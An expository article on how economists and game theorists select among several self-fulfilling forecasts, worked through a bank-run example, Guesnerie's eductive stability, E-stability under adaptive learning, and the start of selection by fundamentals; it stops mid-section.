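# Equilibrium selection among self-fulfilling forecasts

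## Why several different forecasts can all be accurate

A self-fulfilling forecast helps cause the event it predicts. Astronomers can predict the return of Halley's comet without disturbing its orbit, but predictions about people often change what people do. The sociologist Robert Merton drew this contrast in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His main example is a sound bank in 1932, which is ruined when depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their savings. A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts, as when a traffic service predicts an empty road and drivers fill it.

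When a forecast can affect the event it predicts, more than one forecast of that event may be accurate. If a trusted source announces that a bank is safe, depositors leave their money in, which keeps the bank safe. If the same source instead announces that a run is likely, depositors rush to withdraw their money, which makes a run likely. Economists and game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the problem of which self-sustaining outcome occurs when several are possible. A selection criterion is a principle that picks one of these outcomes, or at least rules some out.

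### The reaction map

Let a forecast be a number p between 0 and 1, the probability that someone publicly announces for an event. The reaction map is the function f that gives the true probability f(p) of the event once the forecast p is public. If nobody reacts to forecasts, f is constant and exactly one forecast is accurate. If people do react, an accurate forecast has to satisfy

f(p) = p,

so that it still holds after everyone has responded to it. Such a forecast is self-consistent, and mathematicians call it a fixed point of f.

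In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, showed that at least one self-consistent forecast exists whenever f is continuous (has no sudden jumps). There can be more than one, and their result doesn't determine which one a forecaster will make.

The theorem assumes continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think this assumption misdescribes social life and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that in richer models of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. For the probability of a single event, however, Heitzig argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*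 (2026) that the usual difficulty is too many self-consistent answers rather than none.

Whether more than one forecast can be accurate depends on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route are hermits. A forecast of heavy traffic keeps them away, so the outcome f falls as the forecast p rises, and f can equal p only once. Depositors are trackers, so f rises with p and can equal it more than once.

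Even when f is increasing, there may be only one self-consistent forecast. If the slope of f is below 1 everywhere, f(p) − p falls as p grows, so it can cross zero only once. Two forecasts can both be self-consistent only if there is some range in which raising the announced probability by one percentage point raises the actual probability by at least one point.

### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

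Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that is small enough to work through by hand. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers take the forecast into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. With p as the announced probability of a run, the reaction map is

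f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The numbers are invented. The fixed points are easy to find because f(p) equals p exactly when one of the formula's three brackets is zero, which happens at p = 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Announced probability of a run | True probability after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 |
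| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

Suppose the newspaper's AI has worked out that the chance of a run would be 0.3 if it published nothing. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, 0.3 is a correct private forecast, meaning one that is accurate if the forecaster keeps it secret. If the AI publishes it, readers react and the chance becomes 0.246, so the forecast is wrong. A forecaster therefore cannot ensure that a public forecast is accurate by reporting what would have happened without it.

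The three self-consistent forecasts differ in what happens near them, and the slope of f measures the difference. At a fixed point only one term of the derivative survives:

- at 0.1, the slope is 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4;
- at 0.6, the slope is 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.225;
- at 0.9, the slope is 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64.

A forecaster can start with a guess, work out the true probability that would follow from announcing it, take that as the new guess, and repeat. Close to a fixed point, each round multiplies the guess's distance from that point by roughly the slope. A guess that misses 0.1 by 0.01 misses by about 0.004 after one round and 0.0016 after two. A guess that misses 0.6 by 0.01 moves further away, missing by about 0.012 after one round and 0.015 after two. Starting from 0.55, the guesses fall to 0.538, then 0.523, and reach 0.22 after ten rounds and close to 0.10 after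 fifteen. Starting from 0.65, they climb to 0.83 after ten rounds and 0.89 after fifteen.

The forecast 0.6 is therefore the threshold between starting guesses that lead to 0.1 and those that lead to 0.9. The set of starting guesses that lead to a self-consistent forecast is its basin of attraction. The basin of 0.1 runs from 0 up to 0.6, the basin of 0.9 runs from 0.6 up to 1, and the basin of 0.6 contains only 0.6.

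A threshold like this does not depend on the particular formula. On a graph of f, the diagonal line marks where the true probability equals the announced one. The curve starts above the diagonal, since f(0) is 0.081, and ends below it, since f(1) is 0.946. It crosses downwards at 0.1 and again at 0.9, so a continuous curve must also cross upwards somewhere in between. At an upward crossing, like the one at 0.6, the curve is steeper than the diagonal. Heitzig's own example, in which a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, has the same pattern. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 makes the forecast true, while announcing 0.8 does so "only precariously".

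The forecast of 0.6 is unstable, but it is no less accurate than the other self-fulfilling forecasts. If the newspaper publishes 0.6 once and never revises it, the chance of a run is 0.6. If it publishes 0.61 instead, the true chance is about 0.612, so the forecast is still nearly right. The instability matters only if something in the world resembles repeated revision, such as depositors who keep reconsidering, a newspaper that updates its forecast every morning, or a computer that searches for a self-consistent answer by trial and correction.

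### Crowds of forecasters and lone predictors

Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) models bank runs as a situation with more than one possible outcome. Depositors can withdraw whenever they like, but the bank lends their money to long projects that return little if ended early. If only the people who need cash withdraw, the bank can pay everybody. If everyone withdraws, the bank has to end the projects at a loss and runs out of money, so even a depositor who doesn't need cash does best to withdraw early. According to the Nobel Prize's account of the model in *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022), a rumour of mass withdrawals can start a run whether or not it is true.

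Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no participant could do better by changing only their own choice. A depositor gains nothing by panicking alone or by staying calm during a panic. A coordination game is one with several such equilibria, in which each player does best by matching what the others do.

Depositors in such a game are forecasters too, since each has to guess what the rest will do. Suppose they all put the chance of a run at p. Their behaviour then produces a run with probability f(p). If f(p) differs from p, their shared belief is mistaken, and anyone who understood the situation would give it up. Only beliefs with f(p) = p can last. John Muth's theory of rational expectations (1961), which built on the 1954 results, made this consistency between expectations and what they produce a general principle of economic modelling.

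A lone predictor is a single forecaster, human or machine, whose announcement alone moves the outcome. The newspaper's AI is one if readers believe whatever it publishes. It faces the same equation as the crowd, but it can make either 0.1 or 0.9 true by publishing it. Heitzig therefore says that choosing among the self-consistent answers "is an act". An individual depositor has no such choice. If thousands of others expect a run with probability 0.9, a depositor who insists on 0.1 is wrong and leaves money in a bank that will probably fail.

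Oesterheld and colleagues make the difference precise with a two-player game. One player picks the forecast p and scores highest by matching a number q. The other picks q and scores highest by matching f(p). If both move at once, each takes the other's choice as given, and the Nash equilibria are exactly the self-consistent forecasts. This is close to the depositor's position. If the forecaster moves first and knows that the other player will respond to p, it can compare the consequences of every possible forecast and choose the one that scores highest. A lone predictor could work in either way, looking for a forecast that fits the world as it stands or treating the world as something its forecast controls.

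A lone predictor's power depends on how far people believe its forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster needs to know f, which already includes this belief. If readers ignore the newspaper half the time, and the chance of a run is 0.1 whenever they do, the new reaction map is the average of 0.1 and f(p). Its slope stays below 0.63, so the only self-consistent forecast left is 0.1. A sceptical public can therefore leave the forecaster with no choice of forecast. Deposit insurance, which Diamond and Dybvig proposed as a remedy, can have the same effect, because depositors who know that the state guarantees their money have little reason to react to any forecast.

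### What accuracy leaves undecided

Telling the newspaper's AI to be accurate does not determine which forecast it should publish, because 0.1 and 0.9 both fully satisfy that instruction. In a hundred separate towns, each with a bank and readers like these, about ten banks would suffer runs if the AI published 0.1 in every town, and about ninety would if it published 0.9. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find that they matched in either case. The usual formulas for scoring forecasts do not favor either number, since any formula that treats runs and non-runs alike gives both the same expected score.

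Collecting more data does not help, because all the data come from towns that have already heard the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare a prediction in this position to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Merton had made a similar complaint about the prophet who "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right, but he was writing about prophecies that start out false. A forecast of 0.9 is accurate from the moment it is published, so the objection to it must be that another, equally accurate forecast was available and would have spared most of the banks.

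A depositor is nine times as likely to face a run under one announcement as under the other. The damage also spreads beyond depositors. Diamond and Dybvig stress that runs in their model harm the real economy and are not merely a symptom of other problems.

So something other than accuracy has to determine which forecast gets made, and economists and game theorists have proposed several candidates. Depositors might rule out some forecasts by reasoning alone if they know the situation and know that everyone else knows it. They might instead learn from their errors, which would leave only the forecasts that survive repeated correction and eliminate 0.6. A third proposal keeps only forecasts that depend on fundamentals, such as the bank's actual assets, and discards any that rest on bubbles or on variables the model does not need. Payoffs may also determine the outcome, either because people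 settle on what is better for all of them or because they prefer the action that is safer when they are unsure what others will do. If each depositor sees the bank's condition with a small private error, the several equilibria can reduce to one. A signal unrelated to the bank may determine the outcome because everyone expects everyone else to respond to it. The public forecast may also select an outcome by making it stand out.

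With a single predictor, that last proposal still leaves open what determines which forecast the predictor announces. The choice may be an accident of training, or it may follow a rule that the predictor's makers wrote beforehand. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, using separate code to pick among the self-consistent forecasts.

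## Selection by reasoning: what people can deduce from common knowledge

Guesnerie (1992), in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, argues that everyone has an interest in a correct forecast, but nobody can be sure of making one alone, because "a right forecast must take into account the possibly wrong forecasts of others". He therefore accepts only half of a simple argument that was part of the appeal of Muth's rational expectations, which was that people lose money by forecasting badly, so rational people will forecast correctly.

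Guesnerie therefore set a stricter test. Under it, a forecast is rational only if people could reach it before they have any experience to learn from, by reasoning alone from common knowledge of the situation and of one another's rationality. He called an outcome that passes this test "eductively stable", taking the word "eductive" from the game theorist Ken Binmore.

### Common knowledge and rationalizability

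A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose every depositor has privately read the bank's accounts and found them healthy. Each knows that the bank is sound, but may still withdraw for fear that the others don't know it. If the manager reads the accounts aloud at a meeting of all the depositors, each sees the others listening, and the bank's health becomes common knowledge.

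In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce separately worked out what players can deduce when their rationality is common knowledge. Players first rule out every action that would not be a player's best choice under any belief about the others. Since everyone knows that the others will avoid these actions, some of the remaining actions may have no belief left to justify them. Players rule those out too and continue in the same way, with each round relying on one more layer of "everyone knows that everyone knows". The actions that survive every round are called rationalizable.

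An action is rationalizable if a player can justify it by a chain of reasons that never relies on an eliminated action, even if the player's expectations turn out to be wrong. A Nash equilibrium always survives elimination, because each player's action in it is a best response to the others' actions, which also survive. Players with no other information therefore cannot deduce which of several equilibria will occur. At best, they can find the equilibrium when there is only one.

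### Guesnerie's market

Even that may be impossible. In Guesnerie's example, adapted from Muth, many small farmers decide how much to grow before they know the price. Each grows more if they expect a higher price, but a larger total crop sells for less. Suppose buyers take 12 − 2p units at price p, and farmers who expect price p grow p units in total. The only self-consistent expectation is a price of 4, at which farmers grow 4 units and buyers take all of them.

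The farmers can find this price without any experience of the market:

1. Nobody buys at a price above 6, so no farmer expects more than 6, and the total crop is at most 6 units.
2. Buyers take 6 units at a price of 3, so every farmer can work out that the price will be at least 3.
3. Farmers who expect at least 3 grow at least 3 units in total, which sell for 4.5, so the price will be at most 4.5.
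4. A crop of at most 4.5 units sells for at least 3.75.

The next bounds are 4.125 and 3.9375. Each bound is half as far from 4 as the one before, so the farmers eventually rule out every price except 4. They do all of this reasoning before they plant anything.

Now suppose that buyers take 12 − p units at a price of p, and farmers who expect a price of p grow 2p units. A price of 4 is still the only self-consistent expectation, but farmers can no longer deduce it. Nobody buys at a price above 12. If farmers expected 12, they would grow 24 units, more than buyers would take even for free, so the price might fall to 0. If they expected 0, they would grow nothing, and the price would rise to 12. Each extreme could result from farmers expecting the other, so they cannot rule out any price between 0 and 12.

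The difference lies in the slope of the reaction map, which here gives the actual price that results when everyone expects a price of p. In Guesnerie's general version, buyers take A − Bp units and farmers grow Cp, so the actual price is (A − Cp)/B and the slope is −C/B. It is −1/2 in the first market and −2 in the second. If everyone knows that the outcome lies within a distance d of the equilibrium, and the slope is s, they can deduce that it lies within |s| × d. This is an improvement only if |s| is below 1, so the condition for eductive stability is

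−1 < s < 1.

The sign of the slope only determines whether the outcome errs on the opposite side from the expectation, as it does for farmers, or on the same side, as it does for depositors. The condition makes economic sense because the slope is small when the price hardly depends on the crop, or when the crop hardly depends on the expected price. In both cases, a farmer has little need to worry about what other farmers expect. Seeing what others do also helps, and Guesnerie found that if half the farmers observe the other half's crop before planting, the slope can be anywhere between −2 and 0.

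When supply and demand are curves instead of straight lines, a small slope at the equilibrium may not be enough, because the map may be steeper further away. The farmers then need a common starting bound close to the equilibrium. A government could supply one by promising a price floor, as long as everyone believes the promise. If harvests and demand are predictable, the government never has to buy any crops, because the promise is needed only to start the farmers' reasoning, but if they vary at random, it sometimes has to buy some.

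### What depositors can rule out

Return to the bank with three self-consistent forecasts, but leave out the newspaper, so that each depositor forms their own expectation. They all know the reaction map f, and they know that the others know it. At first any chance of a run from 0 to 1 seems possible. A depositor who expects a run is more inclined to withdraw, so the chance of a run is lowest if everybody is as calm as possible and highest if everybody is as frightened as possible. Applying f to the two ends of the range gives the next range. (The map f actually dips by about 0.0001 just above p = 0 before it starts to rise, which is too little to affect these figures.)

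| Round of reasoning | Lowest possible chance of a run | Highest possible chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.946 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 0.926 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.915 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.909 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The range shrinks towards the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 but never becomes narrower than that. The depositors have learned that a run is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain, which barely helps them decide whether to withdraw.

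Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that in such games the largest actions to survive elimination always form an equilibrium, and so do the smallest. In a game with strategic complementarities, each player gains more from raising their own action when the others raise theirs. Their examples include arms races, the adoption of new technologies and some versions of Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs. The survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) describes these games as useful in every field of economics.

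The bank example shows why the theorem holds. The most pessimistic forecast a depositor can justify is the one that would be correct if all the others held the most pessimistic forecast they could justify. The upper bound therefore falls from 1 to f(1), then to f(f(1)), and so on. It keeps falling while f(p) is below p and stops at the first point where the two are equal, which is the largest self-consistent forecast. The lower bound rises in the same way to the smallest self-consistent forecast.

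Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that these bounds can be too wide to be useful. Diamond and Dybvig's model, in its simplest form, is an extreme case. Depositors who don't need cash can only wait or withdraw, and they wait in one equilibrium and withdraw in the other, so nobody can rule out either action by reasoning.

Depositors cannot rule out expectations between 0.1 and 0.9, even those that would be wrong if everyone held them. If everyone expected 0.3, for example, they would all be wrong, but depositors can have different expectations. Suppose the chance of a run is the average of f over depositors' individual expectations. If a quarter of them expect 0.9 and the rest expect 0.1, the chance is exactly 0.3. Both expectations can be justified, since each would be correct if everyone held it. A depositor can therefore justify expecting 0.3 without attributing a mistake in logic to anyone.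 *Expectational coordination in simple economic contexts* (Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni, 2009) proved that in models with many small participants, the outcomes that survive this reasoning have no gaps between them, so every value from 0.1 to 0.9 remains.

When people reinforce one another's expectations and there is only one equilibrium, reasoning is always enough to find it, because the upper and lower bounds must meet there. Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni call uniqueness "the Graal" for this reason. For the sceptical public from the previous section, whose only self-consistent forecast is 0.1, the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.52, then 0.30, 0.17 and 0.12, while the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.09 and on towards 0.1. When people offset one another's expectations, as the farmers do, reasoning may not find the equilibrium even if there is only one. A high price expectation leads to a low price,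 so the bounds can stop at two prices that justify each other, such as 0 and 12, on either side of the equilibrium.

### Starting from a shared belief

Eductive stability also has a local version, which applies to each of the three forecasts separately. Suppose it were common knowledge that the outcome is close to a particular equilibrium. The equilibrium is locally eductively stable if people could then deduce that the outcome is exactly that equilibrium.

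If depositors start from common knowledge that the chance of a run is between 0.05 and 0.15, they can deduce that it is between 0.085 and 0.125, then between 0.094 and 0.111, and so on until only 0.1 is left. The slope of f is below 1 at 0.9 too, so the same argument works there, although the range narrows more slowly.

At 0.6 the slope is above 1 and the argument fails. If the depositors suppose the chance is between 0.55 and 0.65, they can deduce only that it is between 0.538 and 0.660. The true chance could lie outside the range they started with, so this reasoning gives them no grounds for believing their supposition.

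Depositors can thus reason their way to 0.1 or 0.9 from nearby, but not to 0.6. This narrows the selection but leaves open the more important choice between 0.1 and 0.9, because depositors end up at whichever one they were already close to. Anything that established a suitable starting range could settle that choice, and for the low forecast the range can be wide. If a central bank could make it common knowledge that the chance of a run was below 0.5, depositors would reason their way to 0.1. Like the government's price floor, the central bank's promise would work by changing what depositors think the others might expect.

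### How much knowledge the argument requires

The most obvious objection is that real people do not know this much. Guesnerie agrees that common knowledge of rationality goes well beyond ordinary rationality, and calls it a strong form of collective rationality. The farmers must also know the supply and demand of the whole market, and the depositors must know f. A depositor who doubts whether the others have followed the argument cannot rely on its later rounds.

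He answers that people may well carry out one, two or three steps, and that these already point in the right direction. In the first market, three steps beyond the initial ceiling of 6 confine the price to between 3.75 and 4.5. At the bank, two rounds narrow the range to between 0.093 and 0.926. Unlimited reasoning would narrow it only slightly further, so even depositors who reasoned perfectly would be left with a wide range.

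The local version can work with much less knowledge. Evans, Guesnerie and McGough (2014), in *Eductive Stability in Real Business Cycle Models*, describe a "low-tech" reading that involves no beliefs about other people's beliefs. The only test is whether the outcome must stay close to the equilibrium when everyone believes that it will be close. For the bank, this gives the same condition on the slope. At 0.1, if all depositors believe that the chance lies between 0.05 and 0.15, the resulting chance is inside that range, whatever value within it each depositor expects. At 0.6, a shared belief that the chance lies between 0.55 and 0.65 can turn out false. The low-tech reading does not explain where the shared belief came from, and at the bank that belief determines whether the outcome is 0.1 or 0.9.

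### When a single equilibrium is out of reach

A second objection is that the test may be too hard to pass. In the final version of their article, published in 2019, Evans and colleagues applied it to the real business cycle model, a standard model of the whole economy in which households decide how much to consume and save. The model has only one equilibrium, yet they found that "eductive stability never obtains".

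This is because these households plan over an unlimited future, so small errors can add up. If they expect the capital stock to be slightly above its equilibrium level for many years, they also expect lower interest rates, so they consume more now and save less. Each year of low expected interest adds to the shortfall in their savings. If the period is long enough, the capital stock ends up further below its equilibrium level than they had expected it to be above. A shared belief that capital will stay within some narrow band therefore doesn't guarantee that it will, and the elimination cannot begin. In the 2014 version, Evans and colleagues proved this for every band, however narrow, and for all the usual assumptions about households' preferences and firms' technology. But when people plan only a short way ahead, their expectations often pass the test.

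Evans and colleagues regard the failure of a standard single-equilibrium model to pass the test as a warning that coordination is fragile, although it could also suggest that the test demands too much. In their view, events may eventually contradict any shared view of the future that is near the equilibrium but not exactly on it. They call this an "expectational crisis", and it can take a long time to arrive. In their model, if the parameter for how strongly households' plans respond to expectations is 0.1, capital stays inside the band for at least nine periods under the kind of mistaken belief described above.

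Their reading is more convincing as a claim about fragility than as a prediction of where people will end up, because people who cannot deduce an equilibrium may still learn it. In his market, Guesnerie compared deduction with a family of learning rules in which each new forecast is a weighted average of the farmer's last forecast and the latest price. If farmers can deduce the equilibrium from a given starting bound, all these rules lead to it from there. Some of the rules may lead there even when farmers cannot deduce the equilibrium. Evans and colleagues similarly found that households in the business cycle model that revise their expectations slowly can drift outside the band on which they first agreed, but still eventually reach the equilibrium for a wide range of parameters.

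## Selection by learning: which forecasts survive correction after errors

Adaptive learning is economists' term for the search for an equilibrium by trial and error. *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics* (Evans and McGough, 2020) bases it on the principle that "economic agents should be about as smart as economists". An economist forecasting inflation fits a simple statistical model to past data and refits it when new data arrive, without assuming that everyone else already knows the right answer. If depositors forecast bank runs in the same way, they will abandon some self-consistent forecasts and keep others.

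### E-stability

Suppose people correct their forecast a little at a time. When the true probability f(p) is higher than their forecast p, they raise the forecast, and when it is lower they reduce it. The larger the error, the faster they move:

dp/dt = f(p) − p.

The forecast can stop moving only at a self-consistent forecast, where f(p) = p. A self-consistent forecast is expectationally stable, or E-stable, if forecasts that start close to it move towards it. Evans and Honkapohja developed this test into a general method in their book *Learning and Expectations in Macroeconomics* (2001).

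To see what the test requires, let e be the small distance between people's forecast and the self-consistent one, and let s be the slope of f there. The true probability is then about s × e away from the self-consistent forecast, so the distance changes at the rate

de/dt = (s − 1)e.

The forecast error shrinks if s is below 1, however negative, and grows if s is above 1. Eductive stability is stricter because it also requires s to be above −1.

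In the bank example, the slope is below 1 at 0.1 and 0.9 and above 1 at 0.6, so 0.1 and 0.9 are E-stable and 0.6 is not. Gradual correction has the same basins of attraction as repeated revision, so forecasts that start below 0.6 move to 0.1 and those that start above it move to 0.9.

Learning leads to the same conclusion as local reasoning under much weaker assumptions, because depositors only have to watch what happens and adjust, without knowing f or having any view about what the others believe. They end up at one forecast or the other even if they start with no shared belief.

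### Learning from a record of runs

Real depositors never observe f(p). They see only whether a run happened. Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, studied people who learn from such records by least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data. Each period has the same steps:

1. People fit their forecasting model to all the data they have, choosing the numbers that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible.
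2. They use the fitted model to forecast the next outcome, and act on the forecast.
3. Their actions help to produce the outcome.
4. They add the outcome to their data and start again.

The model may include other variables, such as interest rates. If it includes none, the least-squares forecast is just the average of past outcomes. Suppose the bank reopens after every run, and depositors take the share of past years with a run as their forecast for next year. Counting a run as 1 and a quiet year as 0, their forecast after year t is

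new forecast = old forecast + (1/t) × (latest outcome − old forecast).

The latest outcome is on average f(p), so the average correction is proportional to f(p) − p, as in the E-stability equation. As t grows, each outcome counts for less, random errors average out, and the forecast follows the equation more closely. Marcet and Sargent proved that this link between learning and the equation holds in a wide class of models. In these models people can settle only on a self-consistent forecast, and they have zero probability of settling on one that nearby forecasts move away from, such as 0.6.

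Which of the two surviving forecasts depositors reach depends on their town's history. If a town's ten-year record contains five runs, depositors forecast 0.5, and on average that forecast will drift down towards 0.1. But there is about a 15% chance that all of the next three years bring runs, which would raise the forecast to 8/13, or 0.615. That is above the threshold of 0.6, so the forecast would then drift upwards on average. With fifty runs in a hundred years, the forecast would also be 0.5, but it would take 26 runs in a row to lift it above 0.6. Chance events early in a town's record therefore matter far more than later ones. Two towns with identical banks and equally sensible depositors can end up with runs in one year out of ten in one town and nine years out of ten in the other.

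Learning by averaging is also very slow. Even without bad luck, depositors who begin with one year of data and a forecast of 0.5 would need more than a thousand years to lower it to 0.2, because each new year changes the average less than the one before. A proof of where forecasts eventually settle may therefore be of little use in predicting what they will be in fifty years.

### Where learning succeeds and reasoning fails

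Learning and reasoning give different answers when a forecast strongly discourages what it predicts. Suppose commuters choose between a main road and a slower side road, and the chance of a jam on the main road is

f(p) = 1 − 1.5p,

or zero once p is above 2/3. If nobody expects a jam, everyone takes the main road and jams it. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.4, and the slope there is −1.5.

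Commuters cannot deduce 0.4, for the same reason that Guesnerie's farmers could not deduce the price when the slope was −2.

Whether commuters can learn a self-fulfilling forecast depends on how they revise their guesses. The table is calculated as if they could see the exact probability of a jam after each round, which leaves out luck. In the last column, commuters count their first guess as one observation.

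| Round | Adopt the latest result in full | Move a fifth of the way to it | Average all results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.396 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.413 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.906 | 0.406 | 0.399 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.403 | 0.400 |

Commuters who fully revise their forecast after each error overshoot by more each time, until they alternate forever between expecting no jam and being certain of one. Those who revise gradually reach a forecast of 0.4. Marcet and Sargent note in a footnote that small adjustments can be stable when full ones are not.

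If people move a fraction g of the way towards the latest result, each round multiplies their distance from the self-consistent forecast by 1 − g(1 − s). The distance shrinks if

1 − 2/g < s < 1.

With full revision, g is 1 and the condition becomes −1 < s < 1, which is Guesnerie's condition for eductive stability. Reasoning one's way to an equilibrium therefore works under the same condition as learning it with no memory. A commuter who only reasons has no past forecast to average with the new one, so nothing damps the swings from one step of the argument to the next. Revising forecasts only partly makes learning easier when people offset one another's expectations. With g at 0.1, the condition holds for any slope between −19 and 1. Partial revision doesn't help at 0.6 in the bank example, because the slope there is above 1 and the condition fails for every value of g.

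### Discounting old data

Someone who suspects the world is changing has good reason to give recent years more weight. In constant-gain learning, the weight on the latest outcome (the "gain") stays fixed at g instead of falling as 1/t, so older outcomes gradually lose influence. Evans and McGough put typical gains between 0.01 and 0.05 for quarterly economic data.

Every new outcome moves such a learner's forecast, so it keeps fluctuating around a stable value and occasionally moves away from that value altogether. If depositors with a gain of 0.1 expect a run with probability 0.1, eight runs in a row would raise their forecast above 0.6. If they expect a run with probability 0.9, four years in a row without one would lower it below 0.6. The chance of the first sequence is about 1 in 23,000 and of the second about 1 in 700, though in both cases the forecast can also cross 0.6 by less direct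 routes.

Over a very long time these depositors would therefore spend more years near 0.1 than near 0.9, wherever they started. Averaging can't select an outcome in this way, because it leaves people at one outcome for good. The depositors would spend more time near 0.1 because 0.9 lies closer to the threshold for this particular f, not because 0.1 is better for them. Williams (2018), in *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models*, notes that evolutionary game theorists have long used the same mathematics to calculate how often players move from one equilibrium to another.

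A sudden change in beliefs is not enough to show that a second self-consistent forecast exists. In one of Williams's examples, a monopolist learns about the demand for its product with a constant gain. The model has only one equilibrium, yet if shocks to cost and demand are correlated, the firm's beliefs repeatedly escape from it. The price shoots up, then slowly falls back, which an observer might mistake for a switch between two equilibria.

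Hyperinflation is the best-known application to real events. *Learning and Macroeconomics* (Evans and Honkapohja 2009) describes a model by Albert Marcet and Juan Pablo Nicolini with two steady rates of inflation. The lower rate is stable under learning, and the higher one is a threshold, like 0.6 at the bank. Expected inflation usually stays near the lower rate, but a series of bad shocks can push it over the threshold. People then notice that their forecasts are failing and put more weight on recent data, and inflation explodes until the government stabilises it through the exchange rate. The cycle can then begin again. Larger government deficits make these episodes more frequent. According to Evans and McGough, this model fits the recurring hyperinflations in South America well, while the same model with rational expectations conflicts with the main facts.

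### How much the learning rule matters

Different reasonable ways of learning can lead to different forecasts. The commuters reach 0.4 with a gain of 0.2 but not with a gain of 1. The outcome also depends on which variables people include in their forecasting model. Evans and McGough point out that the same equilibrium can pass the E-stability test under one forecasting model and fail it under another, and that extra variables can make the test stricter. Michael Woodford showed in 1990 that people can even learn to rely on a signal unrelated to the economy.

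Some of the proofs also add a restriction to the learning rule. When there are several equilibria, proving that people will reach a particular one usually requires what Marcet and Sargent call a "projection facility", which keeps beliefs within a chosen region. They interpret it as making people ignore observations that conflict with their prior views. Depositors, for example, would have to disregard any runs that would push their forecast past 0.6. A modeller who uses this device has in effect chosen between 0.1 and 0.9 in advance. Without it, depositors who start near 0.1 will probably, but not certainly, stay there. *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound* (2022) examines whether E-stability can select an equilibrium when interest rates are close to zero, and it too starts from beliefs already near the equilibrium under test.

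Marcet and Sargent concede that these learners act on a "continually falsified assumption" that the process they observe is fixed and known, when their own learning keeps changing it. A depositor who averages the frequency of runs over a century assumes the odds were the same every year, although they changed whenever depositors changed their minds. The mistake shrinks as beliefs settle, so it does little to weaken the claim that 0.1 and 0.9 can last. It is a more serious problem for claims about the path beliefs take, and that path determines whether they reach 0.1 or 0.9.

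Defenders of selection by learning can accept that the outcome depends on history and argue that real economies also work this way. Countries with similar economies have different records of inflation and panic, and anyone using a criterion that always picked the same outcome would have to attribute the difference to something else. Evans and Honkapohja (1993), in *Adaptive Forecasts, Hysteresis, and Endogenous Fluctuations*, studied an economy with several steady states in which a large shock or a change of policy can move people from one to another. Because the new state is also stable, a temporary policy can have permanent effects.

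Governments can also make the outcome independent of history by changing the reaction map. In a model that Evans and Honkapohja discuss in their 2009 survey, inflation near the central bank's target is stable under learning, but a bad enough shock to confidence starts a spiral of falling prices and output. If the authorities commit to cutting interest rates and then raising public spending whenever inflation is at risk of falling below a set floor, learning can bring the economy back to the target from any starting point.

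The reply is convincing for events that recur, and it makes testable predictions. A forecast like 0.6 should not last, and the effects of a small shock should wear off, though those of a large one may not. But testing the reply requires a record of past beliefs as well as past events, since either 0.1 or 0.9 could be explained after the fact by choosing suitable starting beliefs. The reply also doesn't apply to a newly opened bank or an event that can happen only once, because there are no past errors to correct.

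## Selection by fundamentals: excluding bubbles and unneeded variables

Learning from errors requires a past record, and different records can lead similar towns to different forecasts. Another way to choose among forecasts is to ignore history and look at which variables each one uses. A forecast of a bank run can reasonably depend on the bank's assets, because these affect whether the bank can pay. On this view, the forecast should not depend on anything that matters only because people expect it to matter.

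Economists developed this idea for models in which today's outcome depends on what people expect tomorrow's outcome to be. In these models, a self-consistent forecast is a rule that people apply in every period, and there can be infinitely many such rules.

### A price that depends on its own future

The simplest model of this kind is

y(t) = a E[y(t+1)] + x(t).

Here y(t) could be the price of a share, x(t) its dividend, and E[y(t+1)] the price that investors expect next period. The number a is a little below 1, because investors prefer money now to money later. Measure prices and dividends as differences from their normal levels, and suppose that half of any difference in the dividend lasts into the next period:

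x(t) = 0.5 x(t−1) + an unpredictable shock.

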